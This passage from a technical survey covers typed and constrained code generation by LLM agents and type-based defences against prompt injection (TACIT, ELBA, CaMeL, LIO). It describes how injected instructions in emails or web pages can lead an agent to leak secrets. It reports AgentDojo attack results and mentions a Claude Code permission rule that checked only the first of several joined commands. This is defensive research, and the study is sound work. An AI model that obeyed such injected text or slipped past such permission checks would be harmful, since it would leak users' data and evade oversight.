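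For Gemini, the share of rejected snippets rose from 3.2% on retail tasks to 89% on telecom tasks, so most telecom turns made no progress. Gemini also solved few telecom tasks with ordinary tool calls, so LACUNA reduced the number it solved only slightly. LACUNA's designers suggest that models write Scala less well than Python because they have seen less of it. The rejected snippets did not damage the simulated company's records, but an agent whose code is almost always rejected is safe only because it does very little.

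Zhou and colleagues report far fewer failures with four stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. Their tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office work with attacks hidden in the data. Runs needed an average of 0.13 retries across the four models, with model averages ranging from 0.05 for Opus 4.7 to 0.19 for GPT-5.4. In 7 of 2,688 runs, the model used up its retries without producing code that passed. The comparison with LACUNA is loose because the tasks and languages differ, but the results suggest that the most capable models have little trouble writing typed code for short tasks.

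### Time, money and the choice of language

Every agent call requires at least one model reply and one compiler pass, and every retry adds one of each. In ELBA's AgentDojo runs, retries took only 3.4% of the total time, but ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL, in which the model writes its whole program before it sees any data. The extra time went mainly to further model calls, which let ELBA's agents react to what they had read.

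An agent that writes programs can need fewer model calls and much less input text than one that makes tool calls one at a time. Zhou and colleagues gave 100 bibliography tasks to ELBA and to a conventional agent with a web search tool, both using Sonnet 5. The conventional agent made about 4 times as many model calls and read about 65 times as much input text. Most of the saving presumably comes from acting through code, so an untyped code-writing agent would share it.

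The worst case is a hole inside a loop. If a program requests a whole number for each of 10,000 invoice lines, it needs 10,000 replies and 10,000 compilations. Requesting a function once and applying it to every line takes one reply and one compilation. The expected type therefore determines whether the program generates code once or every time, which was the choice in the parser example.

A bigger obstacle is that most agents write Python or shell commands. LACUNA needs a statically typed language that can call its own compiler while a program runs, and its prototype adds a new operation to the Scala compiler. ELBA works as a library but needs a language whose types record effects. According to the LACUNA paper, a version for a dynamically typed language could insert the model's code but would give none of the guarantees. Quasar's restricted Python is a compromise for teams that do not want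 their models to write Scala or Haskell.

Shell commands offer less to check because they have no expected type; nearly every command takes text and returns text. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tests three checks that can still be made before a command runs. They verify that the command's syntax is valid, that the program exists, and that the program's help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, the checks together caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two checks caught half of all the errors. Every false alarm came from the third check, because help texts are incomplete.

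The list of installed programs and their options serves as Γ here. Checking commands against it is worthwhile because it requires no typed language and no change to the agent. But a valid command may still do the wrong thing or pass its output to a program that expects different input. The check also misses most of the content of some commands. In `python -c "…"`, the text between the quotation marks is a program in another language, which the shell treats only as a string.

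## Enforcing types while the model writes

LACUNA and ELBA check a program after the model has finished it. If the first line contains a type error, the model still writes the rest of the program before the check finds the error. Constrained decoding checks the program while the model writes it, and blocks every step that would make a valid result impossible.

### Blocking tokens

A language model produces text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Constrained decoding adds a test to this loop. Here s is the text so far and + joins two pieces of text:

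```
repeat
  calculate the model's probabilities for the token after s
  pick a token t
  while no valid program begins with s + t:
    set the probability of t to zero and pick again
  s := s + t
until the model ends the program
```

When a token is blocked, picking another requires a new check but not another run of the model, because the probabilities stay the same. Some token always passes. If a valid program begins with s, the next character of that program is itself a token, because vocabularies include all common characters. Every step leaves s as the beginning of some valid program, and the model may end only when s is itself complete and valid, so any program it finishes is valid.

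Most earlier decoders enforced only syntax, but *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that syntax errors made up only about 6% of the compile errors in TypeScript programs written by open-weight models. Type errors made up about 94%.

A normal type checker can't run the test in the inner loop, because it reports an error for any program that stops halfway, even if the rest could make it valid. Ignoring the unfinished part doesn't help either. In an example adapted from *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the program needs a number and `name` is a string. The expression `1 + name` is wrong if it ends there, but the model may continue with `.length`, and `1 + name.length` is fine. The checker has to work out whether any continuation would make the expression valid.

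### Automata for unfinished programs

An automaton reads text one character at a time and moves between states. Mündler and colleagues build one whose states record the current position in the program's grammar and the type information that applies there, such as the variables in scope and the required type of a function's argument. The automaton can be in several states at once, since `num` may be a finished name or the start of a longer one. It rejects the text when it has no state left to move to.

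An ordinary automaton can enter a state from which no further text leads to a complete program. A prefix automaton has no such states, so a text leaves it in at least one state exactly when some program it accepts begins with that text. The decoding loop can therefore test a new token by feeding it to the automaton and checking whether any states remain.

Mündler and colleagues build the automaton from smaller ones for names, numbers, expressions and statements. The automaton for names accepts only the variables in Γ, so the model cannot use an undeclared variable. The automaton for function bodies blocks the closing brace until every path through the function returns a value.

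Expressions are the hard part, because a partial expression can still change its type. The method first finds the types that the expression could have once the current word is complete. If Γ contains `x`, a number, and `xy`, a string, then the text `x` could turn out to be either, while `xy` can only be a string. The method then searches for a way to get from one of these types to the required type by adding operators, function calls or member accesses such as `.length`. It treats types as points and each of these additions as an arrow between them:

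```
number  ──.toString──▶  () → string  ──call──▶  string
```

The search follows arrows from type to type until it reaches the required type, marking each type it visits to avoid going in circles. It could still run forever, because every TypeScript value has a member `valueOf`, a function that returns the value itself. From `number`, the search could go to `() => number`, then to `() => () => number`, and so on. It therefore skips types more complex than both the starting type and the required type, unless they contain a basic type it has not tried.

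Because the search gives up early, it sometimes misses a path that exists, and the decoder then blocks a valid but unusual expression. It doesn't make the opposite error, because the model can write out any path the search finds as code, using literal values for any arguments.

### A number where a string belongs

Mündler and colleagues give this unfinished TypeScript function:

```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
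  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

The variable `num` is a number, but `parseInt` needs a string as its first argument. The first five rows of this table come from their example, and the others continue it:

| Text so far | Possible next text | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parseInt(num` | `;` | blocked | the parenthesis is still open |
| `parseInt(num` | `ber` | blocked | no variable has a name that begins with `number` |
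| `parseInt(num` | `()` | blocked | `num` is not a function |
| `parseInt(num` | `, 10)` | blocked | the first argument would be a number |
| `parseInt(num` | `.toString()` | allowed | the argument is now a string |
| `parseInt(num.toString` | `)` | blocked | the argument would be a function |
| `parseInt(num.toString()` | `)` | allowed | the argument is a string |
| `parseInt(num.toString()` | `.length` | allowed | this gives a number, but another `.toString()` could follow |

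A syntax-only decoder blocks the semicolon and allows everything else. Without type constraints, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, which does not compile. With them, it wrote `.toString()` and completed the function correctly.

### Fewer compile errors

Mündler and colleagues implemented the method for a large subset of TypeScript and tested it on six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters: three sizes of Gemma 2, DeepSeek Coder 33B, CodeLlama 34B and Qwen2.5 32B. The models wrote functions from descriptions, translated functions from Python, and repaired programs that did not compile, given the compiler's error message. The problems came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming exercises.

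The next table totals their counts of programs that did not compile. The syntax column is a best case, assuming a syntax-only decoder would have fixed every syntax error.

| Task | Programs | No constraints | Syntax only | Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, HumanEval | 3,816 | 292 | 259 | 94 |
| Writing, MBPP | 2,304 | 248 | 233 | 117 |
| Repair, HumanEval | 1,752 | 577 | 541 | 253 |
| Repair, MBPP | 1,488 | 696 | 667 | 351 |

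Translation gave similar results. The remaining errors mostly come from programs that the model didn't finish within the limits on time and length. In one, the decoder stopped CodeLlama from calling `.sort` on a number. The model wrote `.toString` instead, then kept adding string operations without finishing the program.

The effect on correctness was smaller. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of 3.5% in writing and 5.0% in translation, relative to the share without constraints. Gemma 2 2B, for example, went from 29.1% to 30.2% on HumanEval. Over 90% of the HumanEval programs already compiled without constraints, so there was little to gain. In repair, where every program was broken to begin with, the average relative rise was 37%. The median time to write a program increased by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, with a Python implementation that Mündler and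 colleagues had not optimised.

Testing tokens one at a time keeps this overhead low. With Gemma 2 2B, the first token picked was valid in 99.4% of cases. Some earlier decoders checked the whole vocabulary before each pick, and when Mündler and colleagues tried this with their type checker, every problem exceeded the five-minute limit.

The decoder does not support all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and regenerated only the ones that failed. They meant this to imitate a decoder that covers the whole language. The choice matters for interpreting the results because it also ensured that the constraints could not spoil a program that already compiled.

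### When constraints distort the model's choices

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same decoder to every program from the start. They used the same six models, ran each problem ten times and repeated the experiment at three temperatures (the temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is). These are the percentages for HumanEval at the lowest temperature:

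| Model | Passes tests, no constraints | Passes tests, types | Compiles, no constraints | Compiles, types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 | 32.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 67.6 | 98.3 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 | 68.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3 | 46.5 | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3 | 72.3 | 98.1 | 90.9 |

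Unconstrained models wrote more correct programs in every configuration except two, where the difference was too small to be significant. At high temperatures, type constraints helped the two weakest models write more code that compiles, but not more code that works. The decoder's guarantee applies only to finished programs, and constrained models often hit the limit of 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds before finishing.

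This happens because the decoder forbids some valid TypeScript. It does not support user-defined types, imports, or calls to functions defined later in the file. Of 4,231 unconstrained programs by Gemma 2 2B that compiled, the decoder's checker rejected 982, or 23%. One of the rejected programs counts palindromes by calling `isPalindrome`, which it defines further down. Under constraints, the model writes `is`, cannot continue with `Palindrome`, and completes the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The resulting program compiles but gives the wrong answer. In other cases, a block of this kind made the model repeat itself endlessly.

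Biagiola and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to its own output. At the lowest temperature, the constrained programs were significantly less likely than the unconstrained ones on 22% of the problems, and more likely on 2%. Programs that hit the limits were the least likely. On problems that both methods solved, the probabilities were almost the same. This supports the explanation that problems start when the decoder steers a model away from code it would normally write.

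They call the remedy alignment, meaning overlap between the programs the model is likely to write, those the decoder allows and those that are valid in the language. One way to increase the overlap is to train the model. Biagiola and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B with a reward for every program the decoder's checker accepted. Qwen's constrained score on HumanEval rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without constraints. For Gemma the two scores became about equal, at roughly 32%, but mainly because the unconstrained score fell by 3 points. The training problems came from the same benchmarks as the test, so the gains on new problems may be smaller.

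The other remedy is a decoder that allows every valid program. Biagiola and colleagues tested one on TOML, a configuration file format whose syntax is simple enough to cover completely. With the complete decoder, the share of files in which Gemma 2 2B matched the expected answer exactly rose from 31.3% to 48.1%. Qwen2.5 32B improved by one percentage point, and Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model with 80 billion parameters, did not improve. They then forbade the optional space before an equals sign, which has no meaning in TOML. Exact matches fell from 62.5% to 1.9% for Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 48.1% to 28.6% for Gemma. Forbidding comments made no difference, so the drop in accuracy depends on how often the model would use the forbidden feature.

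TOML has almost no type system, and no decoder covers all of TypeScript's. The two studies suggest letting the model write freely, checking the result, and turning on the constraints only when the program fails. Mündler and colleagues tested roughly this procedure. It loses the savings from catching errors early, because the model finishes the failed program before it is checked.

### Other type-aware decoders

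Mündler and colleagues wrote 11,249 lines of Python to support a subset of one language. ChopChop reduces that work by letting a programmer supply a grammar and a set of rules for discarding programs. For any unfinished text, it computes a compact description of all the syntax trees that could result, applies the rules to them all at once, and blocks the proposed token if no tree remains.

In an example by Nagy and colleagues, a model must write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and it has written `1+2` so far. ChopChop blocks `+`, because that would make 2 one of the numbers. It allows another 2, because the model could go on to write `1+221`.

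Their TypeScript rules make the opposite compromise to Mündler and colleagues' search. They keep every well-typed program in the subset and let some ill-typed ones through. Nagy and colleagues tested three small models on 72 simple problems at five temperatures, which makes 360 runs per model. The numbers are programs that compiled:

| Model | No constraints | Syntax only | ChopChop | Mündler and colleagues' decoder |
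|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 214 | 126 | 274 | 337 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 308 | 289 | 339 | 351 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 259 | 236 | 319 | 347 |

Syntax constraints alone did worse than no constraints, because ChopChop's grammar covers less of TypeScript than the models use. Nagy and colleagues give the same reason for scoring lower than the older decoder. On their hardware, ChopChop added between 107 and 173 milliseconds per token for CodeLlama 13B, which takes about 81 milliseconds per token without constraints. They describe this overhead as small, but it more than doubles the generation time.

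ChopChop can also enforce equivalence to a given expression, a property that ordinary types do not express. In a second test, models had to rewrite an arithmetic expression, and the decoder accepted only results that a set of algebraic rules could show to be equal to the original. CodeLlama 7B produced an equivalent expression in 41 of 50 runs with this constraint and in 13 without it. This resembles what stage erasure guarantees for generators, but it applies to one output at a time and covers only equalities that the rules can prove.

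*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that checks C code for dangerous operations. Its example program allocates memory and then stores `16 / num` in it, but the allocation may have failed, and `num` may be 0. The decoder allows the division and the store only where the preceding code rules out both problems, so the model has to write the necessary checks first. The decoder uses an automatic solver to determine whether the code does this, but the solver sometimes can't reach a result. The decoder can then block the token, which is safe but may exclude good programs, or let the model continue and settle the question later.

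Like the other decoders, *AGDecode* restricts what a model can write without changing the model. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) criticises this approach because blocking ill-typed programs teaches the model nothing about types and may worsen its choice among well-typed programs. It proposes writing each piece of code next to the steps that derive its type, so that a model learns both together. The palindrome example supports the criticism, since `isNaN` was well-typed but wrong.

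### Decoders and typed quotations

Constrained decoding and typed quotation both exclude ill-typed code while a program is being built, but they assemble the program differently. A staged generator combines finished pieces. In ⟨x * $(loop (m-1))⟩, the splice supplies a complete expression of type int, so the checker never has to work out how a partial expression could end. A model writes from left to right, so the decoder has to do this at every token. This is why the decoder needs a type search, which no staged language needs, and why it is hard to build a decoder that never rejects valid code.

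A typed generator's guarantee depends on one check, whereas a decoder's depends on a correct check for every token of every program. Mündler and colleagues prove that their method accepts only well-typed programs in a small core language. Their TypeScript version adds many features that the proof does not cover, and they tested it with about 400 unit tests and comparisons with the official compiler. MetaOCaml's checker could contain mistakes too, but it is a modified version of the OCaml type checker that programmers already rely on, whereas a decoder's checker is a second implementation of the language's rules. Biagiola and colleagues found that 0.69% of the constrained programs were invalid, not counting those that hit the limits. Running the ordinary compiler on the finished program catches such cases and takes very little computation.

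### What the model never learns

Compared with checking afterwards, constrained decoding saves the text that a model writes after its first serious mistake, and the further attempts that follow. But blocking a token gives no reason, and the decoder cannot change what the model has already written. This unfinished Rust function, shortened from an example in Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, shows why that matters:

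```
let tag = &msg[..HEADER_SIZE];      // tag points into the text of msg
msg.drain(..HEADER_SIZE);           // removes that part of msg
let prio = tag                      // the model's next token is "."
```

Rust does not allow a program to change `msg` between creating `tag`, which points into it, and using `tag`. A decoder would have to block the dot after `tag`, because it would commit the program to using `tag`. The text up to that point is still acceptable, because `tag` might be the start of a longer name that the program defines later, so the model would have to continue with some such unlikely name. The sensible repair is to copy the header on the first line, but the model can no longer edit that line.

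*Generative Compilation* describes a way to report compiler errors to the model as it writes, without restricting what it can write. A program called a sealor closes the unfinished code by adding the missing brackets and placeholders that can have any type, much like typed holes. The ordinary Rust compiler then checks the result. If it finds an error, the model receives the message and starts again, with its unfinished code in view. The sealor is designed never to reject code that could still be completed, and Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues prove this for a small Rust-like language. The tradeoff is that it misses some mistakes until later in the file.

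The evaluation covered seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex, on translating C libraries into Rust and on using recently changed Rust libraries. Averaged over all models and both tasks, 65.9% of the programs did not compile when the models received no error messages. Error messages after each finished attempt reduced this to 20.7%, and adding messages during writing reduced it to 13.1%. Compared with no feedback, messages after each attempt added an average of 233 seconds. With messages during writing as well, the added time fell to 135 seconds because the models stopped failing attempts earlier. On average, an error was detectable a third of the way through the file.

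Early messages also gave the best test results in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and task, though the gain for the strongest models was small. Opus 4.8 went from 61.0% to 62.3% on translation and from 85.0% to 86.7% on the changed libraries. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, did worse on the second task and often repeated the same faulty beginning.

Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues could not compare their method with constrained decoding because they knew of no constrained decoder for Rust. Building one would mean reimplementing rules that take up about 600,000 lines in the Rust compiler, while the sealor takes about 5,000. Constrained decoding also needs the model's probabilities for every token, which commercial services do not provide in full. Only the companies that run the strongest models could therefore add it to them. Some have done so to make replies follow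 a required JSON format.

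## Types that limit effects and data flow

A checker can enforce only what the types express, and an ordinary result type describes only the answer. In the invoice example, LACUNA fills the hole `agent[Int]("add up the March invoices")` with code that yields a whole number. If a function `pay` is also in scope, the model could write:

```
march.foreach(pay)
march.map(invoice).sum
```

The snippet has type Int because its last line yields a whole number, but its first line pays every invoice on the list. Haskell and Scala 3 have different ways of using types to rule out that first line.

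### Effects in a Haskell type

In Haskell, `pay` would have the type `Int → IO ()`, where `()` means that it returns no useful value. Code that runs `pay` can't fill a hole of type `Int`, for the same reason that ELBA's calculator can't delete files. But most agents have to do more than calculate, and `IO` permits every effect.

A programmer can define a narrower effect type, such as the BibIO type of ELBA's bibliography agent, which may write only entries that come from DBLP. Zhou and colleagues give this agent three operations, simplified here:

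```
dblpSearch      : string → BibIO [DOI]
dblpFetchBib    : DOI → BibIO (Trusted Bib)
appendToBibFile : Trusted Bib → BibIO ()
```

A DOI is a paper's permanent identifier. A program of type BibIO t can use these operations and any effect-free code, and it returns a t. The agent's expected type is BibIO. If the user wants the earliest paper on a topic, the model might write:

```
do hits    ← dblpSearch "differential privacy"
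   entries ← mapM dblpFetchBib hits
   appendToBibFile (earliest entries)
```

Here `mapM` fetches the entry for each paper found, and `earliest`, an ordinary function that the model can write itself, picks the entry with the lowest year. The program type-checks.

A model could try to add an invented entry by calling Haskell's `writeFile` directly. That function has an IO type, which does not fit BibIO, so the checker rejects the program. The model could also pass an invented entry to `appendToBibFile`, but that function accepts only a `Trusted Bib`. The library hides the function that creates `Trusted` values, so the model can get one only by fetching it. The programmer needs both restrictions because each prevents only one of these ways to add an invented entry.

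An agent with a fixed list of tools can follow the same rule if one tool fetches an entry and writes it in a single step. But then the model has to read the entries one by one to find the earliest, whereas ELBA's program computes it.

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with a conventional agent on 100 bibliography tasks and also counted false citations, meaning those with the wrong authors, year or DOI. Of the conventional agent's 1,002 citations, 19 were false, and none of the 925 from ELBA's agent were. The conventional agent composed its citations from search results and memory, while ELBA's agent fetched them, so a conventional agent with the combined tool might also have made no errors. The types don't ensure that an entry is relevant to the topic, and Zhou and colleagues did not count irrelevant entries.

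Zhou and colleagues protect files in a similar way. The agent receives `root`, a value of the hidden type Path that stands for one directory, and can read or write files only through Path values. It can narrow `root` to a single file with `root // "march.csv"` and give a subagent only the narrowed path. Calling `readRIO "/home/ann/diary.txt"` is a type error, because a string is not a Path. The type does not record which directory a Path belongs to, so the library checks at run time that a narrowed path stays inside the original directory.

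Many coding agents rely instead on permission rules that match the text of shell commands. These rules have to anticipate every way of writing a command. Zhou and colleagues cite a fault in Claude Code that a user reported in March 2026, in which the rules checked only the first of several joined commands.

### Capabilities in a Scala type

The value `root` is a capability, a value that code must hold to perform an effect. Scala's ordinary function types do not distinguish functions that have effects from functions that do not. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, adds this information by recording in a type which capabilities a value can reach:

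| Type | What a function of this type may reach |
|---|---|
| `A -> B` | no capabilities (a pure function) |
| `A ->{net} B` | at most the capability `net` |
| `A => B` | any capabilities |

An example from Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)*, uses a capability `net` for the network and another, `fs`, for files. The function `run` accepts only tasks that use the network:

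```
def run(task: () ->{net} Unit) = task()

run(() => net.send("hello"))              accepted
run(() => net.send(fs.read("secret")))    rejected
```

The rejected task accesses both `net` and `fs`, but the type allows only `net`. The compiler infers what each task accesses, so the programmer writes only the limit.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, apply capture checking to holes. In their example, the function `withIO` creates a capability `io` for reading files and lends it to a block of code. These two holes are adapted from it:

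```
withIO[String]           { io => agent("read march.csv using io") }
withIO[String => String] { io => agent("return a file reader using io") }
```

For the hole that needs a String, the model writes `readFile(io, "march.csv")`. The result is plain text, which cannot reach any capability, so the compiler accepts the code.

For the hole that needs a function, the model writes `path => readFile(io, path)`. The checker proceeds as follows:

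1. The function's body uses `io`, so its type is `String ->{io} String`.
2. The function is the result of the block, so the code outside the block would receive it.
3. The name `io` has a meaning only inside the block, so the type of a result outside it cannot mention `io`.
4. No permitted type fits the function, and the compiler rejects the code before any of it runs.

Without this check, the surrounding program could keep the function and use it to read any file after the block had ended. This error resembles scope extrusion, which refined environment classifiers prevent in a similar way. Unlike an escaped variable, which has no value, an escaped capability may still work.

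Giving `io` to a hole is a form of cross-stage persistence, and capture checking limits how long the later code can keep the value. Capture checking also lets a programmer give each phase different capabilities. For example, the code in one hole can read a file through a read-only handle, and the code in the next can work with the text without having the handle. If neither hole has a network capability, the code can't send the text over the network, whatever the model reads in the file.

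Capture checking is still changing. Pham and colleagues explain that it could originally list individual capabilities but could not exclude a whole kind, such as everything tied to one thread of execution. As a result, it did not cover parts of Scala's standard library, including the type for computations that may move between threads. Their extension sorts capabilities into a tree of kinds, so a type can exclude one branch.

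### Wrapping secret data

A sandbox that lets an agent read a contract and send text to a model hosted by another company will not stop the agent from sending the contract to that model. Information-flow control tracks where data goes instead of judging each action separately. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents, distinguishes two goals. Confidentiality keeps sensitive data away from places without permission to receive it, and integrity keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy input.

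Prompt injection attacks a system's integrity, often to obtain confidential data. An attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model may follow them. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that assumes the model will sometimes follow such instructions. Its system, TACIT, is a server that receives Scala code from an agent, type-checks it with capture checking and runs it. The agent itself can be written in any language. TACIT treats the hosted model that writes the code as a possible attacker.

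TACIT wraps the contents of secret files in a type called `Classified`. Its central operation is `map`:

```
trait Classified[T]:
  def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The function passed to `map` has the pure type `T -> U`, so it can compute with the secret but cannot reach any capability. If `contract` has type `Classified[String]` and `out` is a file, then:

```
contract.map(text => text.length)                   accepted
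contract.map(text => { out.write(text); text })     rejected
```

The function on the second line has the type `String ->{out} String`, which is not pure. The accepted line produces a `Classified[Int]`, so even the length stays wrapped. If the agent prints a classified value, the user's terminal shows the contents, but the hosted model receives only the text `Classified(****)`.

TACIT offers a `chat` function for summaries and other work that needs a language model. The function sends classified text to a separate, trusted model and wraps the model's reply. The type system treats this call as pure, so the programmer has to ensure that the trusted model does not keep that text for later conversations.

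In TACIT, the hosted model has to write the function for `map` without knowing what the secret contains. LACUNA allows a nested hole inside it, which a trusted model on the user's computer fills:

```
contract.map(text => local.agent[String]("list the deadlines in text"))
```

When `map` runs, the local model can read the contract and write code that suits it. The compiler checks that code in the same pure scope, so the code cannot send the contract elsewhere either.

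Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample software project with a directory of secrets, such as API keys. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injected attacks and added 11 requests from a malicious user, which makes 131 trials for each model. They ran all of them with and without the `Classified` wrapper:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrapped | Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | MiniMax M2.5, wrapped | MiniMax M2.5, plain |
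|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected attacks that leaked a secret, of 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Malicious requests that leaked a secret, of 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ordinary tasks completed correctly under attack | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Sonnet resisted every injected attack without the wrapper, so the wrapper made a difference for it only against malicious users. MiniMax leaked secrets in response to most malicious requests. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet completed fewer tasks without the wrapper partly because it stopped to warn the user about an injection or ran out of time.

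They also tested how writing Scala instead of making tool calls affected performance. On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, three models scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT, averaged over ten runs per task. On SWE-bench Lite, MiniMax solved 41.7% of the issues with TACIT and 43.3% with tool calls, or about five fewer of the 300 issues with TACIT. These results suggest that typed Scala was not the main reason DeepSeek scored 14 points lower with LACUNA on τ²-bench. TACIT's agents kept the usual loop, in which the model sends one snippet at a time, while LACUNA's had to express the loop in code. But the two studies used different versions of DeepSeek, so the comparison is only suggestive.

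### Labels that rise as a program reads

ELBA takes its information-flow control from LIO, an existing Haskell library. Stefan, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions*, describe its design. Data carries labels, and the relation L ⊑ M means that data labelled L may flow to a place labelled M. The join L ⊔ M is the lowest label to which both L and M may flow. A running program has a current label, which changes according to two rules:

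```
read data labelled d         current := current ⊔ d
write to a place labelled e  allowed only if current ⊑ e
```

In the simplest case there are two labels, with public ⊑ secret but not the reverse. A program that handles a price list and a contract might proceed like this:

| Step | Current label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| start | public | |
| read the public price list | public ⊔ public = public | allowed |
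| write to a public log | public | allowed |
| read the secret contract | public ⊔ secret = secret | allowed |
| write to the public log again | secret | error |

The last step fails even if the program writes only the word "done". LIO uses the current label to protect everything in scope, as *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) explains, and does not track which values came from the contract.

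The same rules protect integrity, using labels that record which sources influenced the data. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a program fetches a page from an untrusted site and tries to write the content to a place that accepts only data the user trusts. The fetch lowers the program's integrity, so LIO stops the write.

A long-running agent would soon become useless after reading one secret if its label could only rise. LIO's function `toLabeled` therefore runs part of a program separately, so that part's label can rise as it reads while the outer program's label stays the same. The outer program receives a sealed result and has to raise its own label only if it opens that result. ELBA uses this for messages. A subagent can read untrusted web pages and write a message, and the main agent can pass the sealed message to `sendDM` without reading it. `sendDM` then checks the recipient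 and the contents against the policy.

LIO makes these checks while the program runs. The effect type, called DC in ELBA, guarantees only that the program uses LIO's operations. Stefan and colleagues preferred run-time checks because labels can depend on users and kinds of data that appear while a system is running, though they acknowledge that checking in advance gives fewer run-time failures. In ELBA, a step that LIO blocks fails like any other run-time error, after earlier steps have taken effect. TACIT instead rejects the whole snippet before it runs if `map` receives an impure function, although it also leaves some checks until run time, such as whether a file lies inside the permitted directory.

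A program that has read a secret can still reveal something about it through its behavior, for example by running forever if the contract contains a certain word and finishing otherwise. LIO addresses this with a clearance, an upper limit on the current label. A program whose clearance is below secret cannot read the contract, so it cannot leak it. Odersky and colleagues do not cover this kind of leak, and they note that code inside `map` could reveal one bit of a secret through its running time.

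### CaMeL writes the program first

CaMeL prevents injected instructions from adding steps by fixing the program before the system reads any untrusted data. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice that arrived today. A planning model sees only this request and writes something like:

```
email  = latest_email()
amount = extract(email, int)
pay(supplier, amount)
```

When the program runs, `extract` uses another model, which has no tools, to find the amount in the email. If the email contains an instruction to send the company's contracts to a stranger, the program has no step that could send them. But the email can still supply a false amount. CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of its source and permitted recipients, as *SPA* explains, and checks this record against a policy for each tool. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but they describe data, unlike capabilities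 in Scala, which give code the power to act.

Fixing the program early makes some tasks impossible. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, nobody can write the program before reading the email. In ELBA, a subagent can read the email first and then choose its tools. Zhou and colleagues wrote policies that lower the subagent's privileges to those of the email's source.

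Odersky and colleagues add that CaMeL's agents have to write in a subset of Python that doesn't let them define functions, because CaMeL's interpreter needs this restriction to track the data. They also argue that CaMeL loses track of a value once its text enters a model's conversation. With TACIT, the text of a classified file never enters the hosted model's conversation, because that model sees only the redacted form.

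### Attacks on a simulated office

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA and CaMeL on the Slack domain of AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with hidden attacks. The domain has 21 tasks and 5 attacks, which make 105 pairs. They ran both systems with four models, with and without information-flow policies.

Every model resisted all 105 standard attacks even without policies, so this test could not show whether the policies work. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a subagent received data with an injected instruction, they removed its real task and gave it only the data, so that the attacker's text became its instructions. Seven rounds gave 735 attacks for each model:

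| Model | Attacks resisted, policies on | Attacks resisted, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT-5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

The perfect scores depend partly on human judgement. AgentDojo counted the attack as successful in 29 of the 2,940 runs in the adversarial test, because one of its attacks only asks the agent to open a fixed web address. Zhou and colleagues inspected all 29 runs and found no violation. Their policies allow an agent to open such a page but block requests that could leak sensitive data.

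The policies reduced the task completion rate from 67–76% to 40–48%, because they also forbid things that the tasks require. Zhou and colleagues respond that a filter that never misses a violation is useful even if it often blocks harmless actions. An agent could act alone when the policy allows an action and otherwise ask the user. They didn't measure how often the agent would have to ask.

CaMeL also completed fewer tasks with policies than without them. With policies and no attacks, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Without policies, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL completed 13 to 17. Policies therefore accounted for most of the incomplete tasks in both systems. Each system expresses its policies in its own way, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work should standardise them.

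Odersky et al. and Zhao et al. ran all four AgentDojo domains with two older models. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the number of successful attacks. The CaMeL figures come from its own paper.

| Model and system | Banking (144 attacks) | Workspace (560) | Slack (105) | Travel (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8%, 0 | 53.8%, 0 | 48.6%, 0 | 1.4%, 0 |
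| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9%, 0 | 50.5%, 0 | 40.0%, 0 | 64.3%, 0 |
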